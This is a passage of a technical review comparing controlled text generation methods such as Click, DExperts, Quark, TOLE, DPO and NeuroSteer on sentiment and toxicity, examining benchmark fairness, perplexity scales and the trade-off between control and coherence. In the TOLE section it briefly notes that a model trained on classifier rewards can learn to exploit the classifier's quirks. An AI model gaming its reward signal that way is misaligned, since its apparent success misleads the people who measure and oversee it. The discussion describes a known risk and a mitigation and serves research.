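### Was the comparison fair?

The same classifier labelled Click's training pairs and graded the continuations. DExperts was trained on human ratings of film reviews, and CTRL on star ratings, so neither had the same chance to learn that classifier's tendencies. DAPT had some chance, because Liu and colleagues used the classifier to choose its training documents, yet it scored only 14% and 13% on opposite-sentiment prompts. Access to the classifier's labels is therefore not enough for good control, though Click used them more directly than DAPT did.

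Zheng and colleagues tried three values each for the weight and the margin on this task but used no validation data, so they may have chosen the settings that scored best on the test prompts. Choosing among so few settings could easily produce a 2-point lead on neutral prompts, but it is very unlikely to produce a 42-point lead on negative prompts.

They also copied the other methods' scores from Liu and colleagues rather than rerunning them. DExperts has adjustable steering strength, and Liu and colleagues had set it at a point where further gains in control on neutral prompts were starting to reduce fluency substantially. A stronger setting would probably have done better on opposite-sentiment prompts, but with higher perplexity. The table shows only one trade-off between control and fluency for each of DExperts and Click.

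### Quark and PPO

The more serious gap is that Zheng and colleagues left Quark and PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, out of their sentiment test. Lu and colleagues had published scores for both on the same test in 2022, and Zheng and colleagues did include Quark in their repetition test. Both methods had the same advantage as Click because they used the grading classifier's score as their training reward. They also had the advantage of being trained on 85,000 prompts from the same web collection as the test prompts.

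Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation* that earlier reinforcement learning methods in this field gave every token in a text the same reward, even though a sentence's tone can change halfway through. Their method, TOLE, rewards each token according to how much it changes a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text has the target sentiment. If the estimate is 0.5 after "The soup was", 0.9 after "delicious", and still 0.9 after "and", then "delicious" gets a high reward because it raised the estimate by 0.4, and "and" gets a middling reward because it changed nothing.

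A model trained on these rewards could learn to exploit the classifier's quirks. To make this harder, TOLE sorts the rewards into intervals and adds random noise within each interval, so that the model learns only roughly which tokens are better. Li and colleagues also used one classifier for training and another for grading, although both were trained on film reviews.

| Method | Positive, from negative prompts | Positive, from neutral prompts | Negative, from positive prompts | Negative, from neutral prompts |
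|---|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | 36.4 | 94.5 | 64.0 | 96.2 |
| PPO | 43.1 | 94.1 | 67.8 | 96.4 |
| Quark | 46.6 | 95.0 | 72.5 | 97.3 |
| TOLE | 69.4 | 97.2 | 72.8 | 98.0 |
| Click | 85.8 | 96.7 | 90.6 | 95.4 |

The PPO and Quark scores come from Lu and colleagues. Li and colleagues report scores for the same two methods within 2 percentage points of these, so the figures for control seem reproducible.

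Omitting Quark made Click look somewhat better than it should have, but Click's main result still holds. Including Quark would have reduced Click's lead on opposite-sentiment prompts from 42 to 39 points with a positive target, and from 27 to 18 with a negative one. Adding TOLE, which appeared a year after Click, narrows the first lead to 16 points but leaves the second at about 18. On neutral prompts with a negative target, Click has the lowest score in the table.

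Indirect evidence from human judges supports the same conclusion. In tests by Lu and colleagues, crowdworkers judged Quark's text more positive than DExperts' in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%. With a negative target, they judged Quark's text more negative in 37% and less negative in 29%. Click's margins over DExperts were wider with both targets. But with a negative target, Quark's text seemed more fluent than DExperts', by 40% to 23%, whereas Click's was about as fluent as DExperts'. Different people judged Quark and Click, so the comparison between them is only rough.

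### Can the perplexities be compared?

Quark's output perplexity was 14.5 with a positive target and 14.7 with a negative one, compared with 57.4 and 51.5 for Click, but the gap may partly reflect differences in measurement. Lu and colleagues give 11.4 for unmodified GPT-2 Large, while Liu and colleagues give 29.3 for the same model on the same kind of prompts, so the two groups must have calculated perplexity or processed the text differently. Lu and colleagues' table mixes the two scales because it lists their own figures beside ones copied from Liu and colleagues. One copied figure also differs from the original. DExperts' perplexity with a positive target is 45.83 in Liu and colleagues' paper and 25.83 in Lu and colleagues', probably because of a typing error.

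Dividing each figure by the same paper's figure for unmodified GPT-2 gives a fairer comparison.

| Method | Positive target | Negative target |
|---|---|---|
| Quark | 1.27 | 1.29 |
| PPO | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| DExperts | 1.57 | 1.57 |
| Click | 1.96 | 1.76 |

Quark is still ahead, but by much less than the raw figures suggest. The ratios are approximate, since a different calculation may not scale every perplexity by the same factor. Quark and PPO were also trained on web prompts with penalties for drifting from the reference model, while Click's cross-entropy term made its output more like film reviews. Either difference could have given Quark's text a lower perplexity when a model scored it as a continuation of web text.

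The TOLE paper reports perplexity on a third scale. Its control scores for GeDi are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, but it gives GeDi a perplexity of 138.3, compared with the original figures of 58.4 and 84.1. On this scale, TOLE's perplexity was 17.1, almost the same as Quark's 16.9 and slightly below PPO's 18.3. TOLE therefore improved on Quark's control with no visible loss of fluency. There is no figure on this scale for Click or unmodified GPT-2, so TOLE and Click cannot be compared on fluency.

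### DPO on film reviews

DPO also did well on sentiment in the paper that introduced it. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on film reviews, then had it write four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, which were two to eight tokens long. A sentiment classifier scored the continuations, and every possible pair from the same opening became a training example, with the more positive text preferred.

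They then plotted how positive the new model's text was against how far the model had drifted from the fine-tuned one, measured by KL divergence. This is more informative than a single score, because almost any method can produce more positive text if the model drifts further. At every level of drift, DPO produced the most positive text. It even beat a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores, although DPO saw only which text in each pair had scored higher.

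This task was easier than making a gloomy web page cheerful, because the first few words of a review rarely determine its tone, the model had already learned to write reviews, and positive sentiment was the only target. The same classifier ranked the training pairs and scored the results. Still, the experiment shows that a contrastive loss can control sentiment with little drift when its training and test prompts come from the same source.

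The same experiment included a baseline that Rafailov and colleagues call "unlikelihood", which is close to Click's contrastive term without its margin and differs from the usual penalty of that name. They left it out of their tests on summarisation and dialogue because it mostly produced meaningless text there, which they attribute to the loss pushing down the likelihood of unwanted text without limit. A loss that can train a model to write short film reviews may therefore fail on longer or more varied tasks.

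### A re-evaluation with three classifiers

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2025) reran published systems under common conditions. They searched a large archive of language-processing papers and kept the systems with usable code and trained models, then added two well-known older systems and two general chat models. The 12 systems they tested did not include Click.

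Nine of the 12 systems could control sentiment. Each generated one positive and one negative text for every prompt, and repeated this with three random seeds. The prompts were the 5,000 neutral ones from the shared test, 1,571 story openings, 625 image captions and similar sentences, and 35 short openings first used to test PPLM. Three classifiers, including the one from the shared test, graded each text, and Lorandi and Belz averaged the results.

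For six systems, the new sentiment scores could be compared with those in the original papers. Prior CTG learns vectors that represent an attribute and places them before the text. BOLT and CAT-PAW adjust token scores during generation.

| System | Prompts | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 35 short openings | 99.7% | 91.6% |
| BOLT | 35 short openings | 80.1% | 64.9% |
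| PPLM | 35 short openings | 78.8% | 82.2% |
| CAT-PAW | 35 short openings | 52.1% | 65.2% |
| DisCup | 5,000 neutral prompts | 94.3% | 92.2% |
| DExperts | 5,000 neutral prompts | 95.4% | 50.5% |

Four scores fell and two rose. Lorandi and Belz conclude that published results may substantially misrepresent what these systems can do. On sentiment, the evidence that results are generally exaggerated depends heavily on DExperts. Without it, scores fell by less than 2 percentage points on average, and four of the remaining five comparisons cover only 210 texts each. Individual systems' scores still moved a good deal in both directions, which is reason enough to distrust small differences between papers.

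A fault in the set-up probably caused the DExperts result. A system with no control would score about 50%, because half of the texts had a positive target and half a negative one. The change of classifiers cannot explain the drop, since the classifier from the shared test also gave DExperts 50.5% across all the prompts. DExperts was also the fastest system, at 0.19 seconds per text, although it has to run three models at every step. Generating many texts at once could explain the speed, but so could a run in which the expert and anti-expert had no effect. In the original study, human judges clearly preferred DExperts' control to unmodified GPT-2's.

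#### DisCup and unlikelihood

DisCup is the system whose training is closest to the losses discussed here. It freezes the language model's weights and trains a prompt for each sentiment. Each prompt is a set of vectors placed before the text. A classifier is used to select which of the likely next tokens fit the target sentiment, and an unlikelihood term lowers the probability of those that do not.

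DisCup scored 92.9%, 92.5% and 89.1% with the three classifiers across all four sets of prompts, so its success at controlling sentiment does not depend on one classifier. GeDi's scores varied more, at 95.0%, 97.6% and 81.0%. The third classifier may be partly responsible, since it missed 27% of the positive texts in a separate test on customer reviews, and GeDi was weaker on positive text anyway.

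DisCup's weakness was fluency. Its output had a perplexity of 117.5, the second highest of the seven specialised systems. Lorandi and Belz also measured SLOR, which corrects a text's log probability for the rarity of its individual words, and DisCup came second to last.

These prompts did not include opposite-sentiment ones, on which DisCup was much weaker. Li and colleagues report that 49.9% of its continuations were positive after negative prompts and 60.8% were negative after positive prompts, both well below Click's results. An unlikelihood penalty can therefore support good sentiment control on neutral prompts, but there is no sign that it matches Click's loss on opposite-sentiment prompts.

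One chat model, Llama 2 70B Chat from 2023, did nearly as well as the specialised systems with no extra training. It reached 90.7% when asked for a positive or negative text, compared with 92.6% for the best system, Prior CTG. Asking may therefore be enough for anyone who only wants cheerful text from a modern assistant.

### Sentiment steering in 2026

Recent work has also moved away from training the model's weights. *From Black Box to Controller* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes NeuroSteer, which changes a model's internal activity while it generates text. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Chen and colleagues counted how often each feature was active in positive and in negative film-review sentences. NeuroSteer amplifies the features whose frequency differed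 most between the two, by an amount the user can set.

NeuroSteer uses wanted and unwanted text to choose features, but it doesn't use a contrastive loss. The table shows the percentage of continuations that had the target sentiment when NeuroSteer was used with GPT-2 small.

| Target and strength | From opposite-sentiment prompts | From neutral prompts | Output perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, 0.1 | 35.5 | 72.1 | 27.3 |
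| Positive, 0.6 | 98.4 | 98.0 | 33.8 |
| Positive, 1.5 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 85.8 |
| Positive, 2.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 125.8 |
| Negative, 1.5 | 90.3 | 91.7 | 25.0 |
| Negative, 2.1 | 92.0 | 93.0 | 38.8 |
| Negative, 3.0 | 96.9 | 97.2 | 76.1 |

The setting with the highest positive score is a poor choice, because increasing the strength from 0.6 to 2.1 raised the score on negative prompts by less than 1 percentage point and nearly quadrupled perplexity. In one example with very strong negative steering, the model continued "I want to know" with little more than a string of insults. A sentiment classifier would presumably still count that output as successfully negative.

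At a strength of 0.6, NeuroSteer appears to beat Click on both control and fluency, with 98.4% positive continuations at a perplexity of 33.8. But Chen and colleagues tested NeuroSteer on a smaller model than the one used for Click, with a different classifier and prompts from another sentiment dataset. The figures they list for older methods match those of Liu and colleagues, and their row for unmodified GPT-2 matches the 2021 figures for GPT-2 Large, including the 0% on negative prompts. Their comparison omits Click, Quark and TOLE, so the claimed lead of 42 points on negative prompts is over LM-Steer, a 2024 method that scored 57.3%.

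A second experiment suggests that the prompts were easier than those of Liu and colleagues, who had selected negative prompts from which GPT-2 Large produced no positive text. Unmodified Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, already produced positive text for 41.0% of the negative prompts. NeuroSteer raised that share to 74.1%, and perplexity fell from 16.2 to 14.7. This 33-point gain is a more reliable guide to the method's strength than the 99% on GPT-2, because the baseline was measured on the same model.

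## Why did results differ from task to task?

Click reduced toxicity but made the text slightly less fluent. On sentiment, its output perplexity was nearly twice that of unmodified GPT-2, and on neutral prompts it only matched DExperts. In the same paper, unlikelihood training barely affected toxicity but came fairly close to Click on repetition. Several of the explanations below could be true at once, and most of the evidence for them is indirect because almost no studies change only the task.

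### Is it harder to produce than to suppress?

A chatbot can avoid toxicity by changing the subject. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a person talks about surfers who hurt themselves by doing stupid things, and several trained chatbots offer to discuss something else, such as kittens or a soft drink. These replies are safe, but a continuation of a gloomy web page that avoided the topic in the same way would not be positive.

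Suppose that after a gloomy opening, 90% of a model's continuations are negative, 9% are neutral and 1% are positive, and that training removes nine tenths of the negative share. Once the shares are rescaled to total 100%, about 47% are negative, 47% neutral and 5% positive. The success rate rises from 10% to 53% if the goal is only to avoid negative text, but from 1% to 5% if the goal is to produce positive text.

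Liu and colleagues ran the closest test, an anti-expert-only version of DExperts. In the full method, the probability of each next token is proportional to P × (P⁺ / P⁻)^α, where P, P⁺ and P⁻ are its probabilities under the base model, the expert and the anti-expert, and α sets the strength. The reduced version replaces the expert with the base model, which gives P × (P / P⁻)^α. With α at 2, a token twice as likely under the anti-expert as under the base model keeps a quarter of its probability before rescaling. A cheerful word gains only to the extent that it is less likely under the anti-expert than under the base model.

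They also generated text directly from the expert. The table gives all the results as percentages. Lower is better in the first row and higher is better in the others.

| Measure | GPT-2 Large | Anti-expert alone | Expert alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation in 25 | 52.0 | 19.1 | 46.4 | 12.8 |
| Positive text from neutral prompts | 50.0 | 60.7 | 79.8 | 94.5 |
| Positive text from negative prompts | 0.0 | 4.4 | 43.8 | 36.4 |
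| Negative text from neutral prompts | 50.0 | 66.0 | 75.7 | 96.2 |
| Negative text from positive prompts | 0.9 | 6.3 | 38.3 | 64.0 |

In DExperts, the anti-expert contributed more to reducing toxicity, while the expert contributed more to steering text toward positive sentiment. On toxicity, the anti-expert alone achieved 84% of the full method's reduction and the expert alone 14%. On sentiment, with a positive target and neutral prompts, the anti-expert alone achieved 24% of the full gain and the expert alone 67%.

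The comparison is not entirely fair, because Liu and colleagues used a strength of 2.0 for both versions on toxicity, but on sentiment they used 2.0 for the anti-expert alone and 3.2 for the full method. A stronger anti-expert would probably have controlled sentiment better, but it would probably also have produced worse text, because its output perplexity with a positive target was already 46.0, against 45.8 for the full method. The opposite-sentiment prompts were deliberately extreme, but the same pattern appears with the neutral prompts.

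The anti-expert reduced toxicity, but it also raised output perplexity from 25 to 52, compared with 32 for the full method, and lowered Dist-3 from 0.85 to 0.73. Liu and colleagues suggest that contrasting the anti-expert with the base model is less effective than contrasting it with an expert.

This experiment shows that, for DExperts, steering away from an attribute is enough for toxicity but not for sentiment. The same is plausibly true of training losses that only make unwanted text less likely. But this cannot explain Click's mixed results, because Click trains on wanted samples as well as unwanted ones, and its lead was largest on opposite-sentiment prompts, where the model most needs to produce something new.

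### Does toxicity sit in fewer words?

When a single insult makes a reply toxic, a loss can fix it by changing the probability of one word. It has to change many words to alter sentiment that is spread over a passage, which is more likely to harm fluency.

Annotators tend to mark toxicity in very short stretches. *UTNLP at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes the data for a competition on finding the toxic parts of online comments. Of 8,629 sentences, 8,101 contain at least one marked stretch. The sentences average 35 words and the marked stretches 2.29, although the longest stretch has 176. The vocabulary is narrow too. *UniParma at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021), written for the same competition, describes a script of fewer than 80 lines that looks up words in a list compiled from the training data, with "stupid" and "idiot" at the top. The script performed almost as well as a neural network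 with millions of parameters.

*Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes a newer dataset in which the median toxic stretch is one word and the mean is 1.91, but the stretch is the whole sentence in 33% of the annotated examples. These figures are compatible only if many of those sentences are very short or the averages exclude them. Annotators may also pick out the rudest word even when the rest of the sentence contributes to the insult.

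The evidence on sentiment comes from models classifying text rather than generating it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) identifies a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks sentiment. Erasing the activity along this direction at every token lowered the model's accuracy in classifying film-review sentences by 38%, to 62%. Erasing it only at commas lowered accuracy by 18%. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have been storing a summary of the preceding words there.

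Measured instead by the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong answers, the commas accounted for only about a quarter of the effect (18% out of 71%). A summary at a comma may still come from one strongly worded adjective earlier in the sentence. The experiment shows that a model's record of sentiment is spread out, but it doesn't show that the sentiment in the text itself is spread out.

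*Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024) argues that a few words determine a text's toxicity and sentiment. For example, changing "masterpiece" to "failure" reverses the sentiment of a sentence about a novel. The paper's method, DATG, has the model write several continuations of a prompt and scores them with a classifier. It then links the words of these continuations in a graph, weighted by the scores, and uses a ranking algorithm to find the words most associated with the wanted and unwanted attributes. When the model writes a new continuation, DATG makes the first group of words more likely and the second less likely.

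The researchers tried this on five models of 2.7 to 13 billion parameters. They compared it with adding an instruction to the prompt and with PREADD, which adjusts token scores according to the effect of an added prompt. Each cell below gives the average result, then the output perplexity. Toxicity is measured by the average Perspective API score, and sentiment by the percentage of texts with the target sentiment.

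| Task | No control | DATG | Added instruction | PREADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, random prompts | 0.131 / 27.2 | 0.114 / 31.5 | 0.153 / 30.6 | 0.114 / 47.4 |
| Toxicity, most toxic prompts | 0.351 / 33.2 | 0.231 / 33.9 | 0.362 / 34.1 | 0.287 / 58.1 |
| Negative prompt, positive target | 36.6 / 32.0 | 45.9 / 32.2 | 40.8 / 55.6 | 39.8 / 61.5 |
| Positive prompt, negative target | 21.0 / 35.2 | 31.9 / 35.8 | 36.3 / 56.3 | 28.2 / 62.6 |

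Adjusting a few words worked on both tasks, so sentiment is concentrated enough to control this way. But DATG removed about a third of the toxicity on the most toxic prompts, while it reduced the share of texts that missed the target sentiment by only about a seventh. This is weak evidence that toxicity depends more on individual words than sentiment does, because the two scales differ. The idea is still plausible, and a direct test would measure how many tokens a trained model has to change on each task.

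### Control against coherence

Zheng and colleagues suggest that Click has higher perplexity on sentiment because a prompt with the opposite sentiment may force the model to choose between the target sentiment and a natural continuation.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, provide a way to measure the two sides separately. They take a question and two matched answers, one that expresses a concept and one that expresses its opposite. "Preference" is the model's leaning towards the concept, and "utility" is its ability to give a coherent, relevant answer of either kind. If A and B are the probabilities of the two answers, the measures are:

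preference = log(A / B)

utility = log((A + B) / (1 − A − B))

Preference is the gap in log likelihood between the wanted and unwanted answers, which Click's contrastive loss is meant to widen. Utility is the log odds that the model gives either answer, so it falls when their combined probability falls, as can happen during likelihood displacement. Suppose the wanted answer has a probability of 0.02 and the unwanted answer 0.08, and training changes these to 0.03 and 0.001. Preference rises from −1.4 to 3.4, but utility falls from −2.2 to −3.4, even though the wanted answer has become more likely.

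Xu and colleagues applied this to two chat models of 7 and 9 billion parameters. They changed each model in three ways: retraining the weights of one layer, training a small add-on to those weights, and adding a vector to the layer's activity. They then scaled each change up or down. The tasks covered psychopathic personality traits, power-seeking and ten other concepts. In every case, preference rose roughly in a straight line as the change got stronger, then levelled off. Utility stayed near its maximum for small changes and declined for larger ones.

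They suggest that a strong change pushes the model's internal activity outside the range that its later layers learned to handle. Curves based on this idea fitted the measurements closely, with R², the share of variation explained, mostly above 0.95. But the curve for preference has nine adjustable parameters, so a close fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, though the trade-off does not depend on this explanation being right.

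Opposite-sentiment prompts require a larger change than neutral ones. With a negative target, Click raised the share of negative text from 50% to 95.4% on neutral prompts, a shift of 3.0 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of success). On positive prompts, it raised the share from 0.9% to 90.6%, a shift of 6.9. If utility declines as the shift grows, fluency should fall more on opposite-sentiment prompts.

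Xu and colleagues assume that both answers in a pair have the same utility. That assumption probably fails for prompts with gloomy openings, which they did not test, because a cheerful continuation is often less coherent than a gloomy one. The formula would then count some of the difference in coherence as preference.

The other evidence is mixed. In the DATG experiments, an added instruction raised perplexity by 60% to 74% on sentiment but by only 3% to 12% on toxicity. The larger increase on sentiment looks like the result of a conflict between instruction and prompt, but the instruction did not reduce toxicity at all, so the degree of control was not equal across the two tasks. PREADD raised perplexity by similar proportions on both tasks, 74% to 75% on toxicity and 78% to 92% on sentiment. DATG itself raised success on opposite-sentiment prompts by 9 and 11 percentage points with almost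 no increase in perplexity, which fits the flat part of the utility curve.

Human judgments also gave little sign that steering sentiment must reduce text quality. Liu and colleagues asked judges to compare continuations of negative prompts generated with a positive target. The judges found DExperts' continuations more fluent and more relevant than those of every other method, including unmodified GPT-2. With a positive target, better training pairs nearly halved Click's perplexity and slightly improved control, so much of the loss in quality came from how Click was trained.

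There is good evidence that strong control generally trades off against coherence, but it is only plausible that this trade-off affected Click's sentiment results. Zheng and colleagues report one perplexity for each target sentiment. Separate figures for neutral and opposite-sentiment prompts would show whether the opposite-sentiment prompts raised perplexity.

#### A loss that protects both answers

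Xu and colleagues used their analysis to design a training loss called SPLIT. It combines a margin on the likelihood gap, as in Click, with cross-entropy on both answers:

λ₁ × (−log A) + λ₂ × (−log B) + γ × max(0, θ − log(A / B))

where θ is the margin and λ₁, λ₂ and γ are weights. The margin term pushes B down until the gap is wide enough, while the second cross-entropy term keeps pushing it up. This makes it harder to widen the gap by making both answers improbable, a risk that Click limits only indirectly.

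On the ten concepts, SPLIT scored highest for expressing the target concept in all six combinations of model and type of change. On a combined score for concept, instruction-following and fluency, it scored highest in four. In the other two, RePS, an existing preference-based loss, scored slightly higher.

### Differences between Click's experiments

The attribute was only one of many things that changed between Click's three tests.

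| | Toxicity | Sentiment | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | BlenderBot, 365M | GPT-2 Large, 774M | GPT-2 Base, 124M |
| Prompts for making pairs | Conversations with a chatbot | First two tokens of film-review sentences | First 32 tokens of Wikipedia passages |
| Test prompts | More of the same conversations | Openings of web texts | More Wikipedia passages |
| Weight of the contrastive loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
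| Margin | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Training time | 30 minutes, one GPU | 20 minutes, one GPU | 3 hours, two GPUs |

Sentiment is the only task where the model was trained on one kind of text and tested on another, which could easily have made its output less fluent. Two of Liu and colleagues' baselines offer a rough test of this. With a positive target, GPT-2 Large's output had about twice the perplexity after cross-entropy training on film reviews as after the same kind of training on web documents. The two training sets also differed in size and in how the text was selected, but the film-review model often wrote about films, which suggests that the subject matter contributed.

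On web prompts, Click controlled sentiment better than methods trained on web text, so a change of domain does not explain its scores for control. A change of domain does not always hurt performance, either. Lu and colleagues trained their Quark model to avoid toxic text, and when they tested it on creative writing prompts, outside its training domain, it still produced toxic text less often than any method they compared it with. Avoiding insults probably carries over more easily from one kind of text to another than writing like a favourable film review.

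The contrastive weight may also matter. Zheng and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 on both tasks, and chose 0.5 for toxicity and 0.1 for sentiment. That would make sense if a high weight damaged fluency more on sentiment, but they published the effect of varying the weight only for toxicity.

They also handled unlikelihood differently across tasks. For toxicity, they trained the unlikelihood model themselves and gave the penalty a weight of 0.1, the lowest of three values they tried. For repetition, they copied the scores from earlier papers. The shape of unlikelihood's gradient already makes it better suited to loops than to rare insults, and the low weight may have widened that difference.

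The toxicity measure is also much stricter than the sentiment one, because it counts a prompt as a failure if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. Click's best sentiment result was 96.7% positive continuations, with a positive target and neutral prompts. If each continuation had the same independent chance of missing the target, about 57% of prompts would produce at least one miss, which would be a poor result by the toxicity measure.

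The experiments did differ in these ways, but nobody has measured how much each difference contributed to the mixed results. The most useful test would be to train Click on the openings of web pages and leave the rest of the sentiment experiment unchanged.

### How much room was left on neutral prompts?

On neutral prompts, DExperts was already within 5.5 percentage points of the best possible score with a positive target and 3.8 with a negative one, so Click's 2-point lead with a positive target is weak evidence about the loss. On toxicity, the best rival was 16 points short of the best possible score, so Click had more room to improve.

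When scores are close to 100%, differences are easier to see in the share of continuations that miss the target sentiment. With a positive target, Click reduced this share from 5.5% to 3.3%, a fall of 40%. With a negative target, Click missed 4.6% of the time and DExperts 3.8%, so Click missed about a fifth more often. Scores near the maximum can hide an improvement, but they don't explain why Click did worse than DExperts. Quark and TOLE also scored 97% to 98% with a negative target, so there was still some room for Click to improve.

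The ceiling therefore limited how far Click could lead on neutral prompts, but it does not explain the results on opposite-sentiment prompts, where DExperts left much room for improvement, or the results on perplexity.

### Are the attributes stored differently?

A loss might also suit one attribute better than another because the network represents them differently. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested this idea for unlearning, which is further training to remove something a model has already learned. Their targets were toxicity and hazardous knowledge, such as information useful for biological or cyber attacks.

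The objective for hazardous knowledge, which extends an existing method called RMU, turns the model's internal representation of hazardous text towards a random direction while keeping its representation of ordinary text pointing the same way as before. Using this objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2–3%.

They then designed an objective for toxicity. They trained probes on the last token of each text at several layers, and each probe gave a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. The loss squares the dot product of each direction with the model's representation of a toxic text and sums the results over nine layers. It reaches zero when the representations contain nothing along the toxic directions. This objective reduced toxicity by 6–24% across four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

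The choice of layers matters because the toxic direction changes from layer to layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the toxic directions from most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Training on one or two layers left toxicity close to its original level, while training on groups of three or more reduced it further on average. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves a model's toxic vectors almost intact and bypasses them.

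The benefit was smaller once Atil and colleagues accounted for general knowledge. Their combined score runs from 0 to 1 and rises with lower toxicity and better answers on MMLU. It increased from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 for the other three models. The two objectives also use different directions and different numbers of layers, so the experiment does not show which change helped. The objective for hazardous knowledge failed on Llama even at its own task, with a combined score of zero, so the choice of model can matter as much as the goal.

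The results support choosing different objectives for hazardous knowledge and toxicity. No one has tested whether toxicity and sentiment differ in the same way. They may be more alike than toxicity and factual knowledge are, since researchers have found directions in a network's activity that track each of them.

### The same objectives on three tasks

The best-controlled comparison across tasks comes from Korbak and colleagues. They trained the same small network from scratch on the same amount of text, using either cross-entropy or one of five alternatives: conditional training, filtering, unlikelihood, reward-weighted regression and advantage-weighted regression. They tuned the settings separately for each objective and task.

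The tasks were to avoid toxic text, personal information and violations of PEP8, the Python style guide. A classifier scored toxicity, and automatic tools counted the other two. To measure general ability, Korbak and colleagues estimated how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3 or, for code, of a larger programming model. An objective is on the "frontier" if no other objective does better at avoiding unwanted text or at preserving general ability without doing worse at the other.

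Only conditional training, which marks sentences as good or bad, was on the frontier for all three tasks. Its average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for cross-entropy, and it was best on both measures for that task. Filtering always came first or second at removing the fault, but on personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other objective. The two regression methods removed little of any fault and considerably reduced general ability.

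Unlikelihood's results varied most from task to task. In the adversarial test in the table, another language model spent ten rounds searching for prompts that would provoke the fault.

| Task | Reduction in the fault | Under adversarial prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Substantial | Most robust objective by a wide margin | Very low accuracy at predicting a passage's last word |
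| Personal information | Slight | Least robust objective | Same accuracy as cross-entropy on that test |
| Code style | Slight | More robust than cross-entropy | Lowest scores on programming problems |

Unlikelihood training succeeded on toxicity, but in Click's test it achieved nothing beyond fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues applied the penalty from the start of training, while Zheng and colleagues briefly fine-tuned a finished chatbot with a low penalty weight. A weak result in one experiment therefore does not mean that unlikelihood will always fail at that task. The toxicity model also predicted words poorly, which suggests that the penalty damaged it more generally.

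All three tasks only require a model to avoid something, so the difference between suppressing text and producing it cannot explain why unlikelihood's results varied so much. One possible reason is that toxic text reuses a small vocabulary. Each penalty on "stupid" helps in many later contexts, whereas a penalty on one person's name does little to suppress other names. In code, the same tokens may follow the style guide in one place and break it in another, depending on the lines before them. Korbak and colleagues did not test this explanation.

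Their results may not carry over to Click, because they did not test sentiment or a contrastive loss on sequence likelihood. They found that training with labels from the start worked better than adding them later. On personal information, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used from the start and 0.0018 when introduced halfway through. Click, like most of the losses in this field, starts from a model that has already learned the unwanted text.
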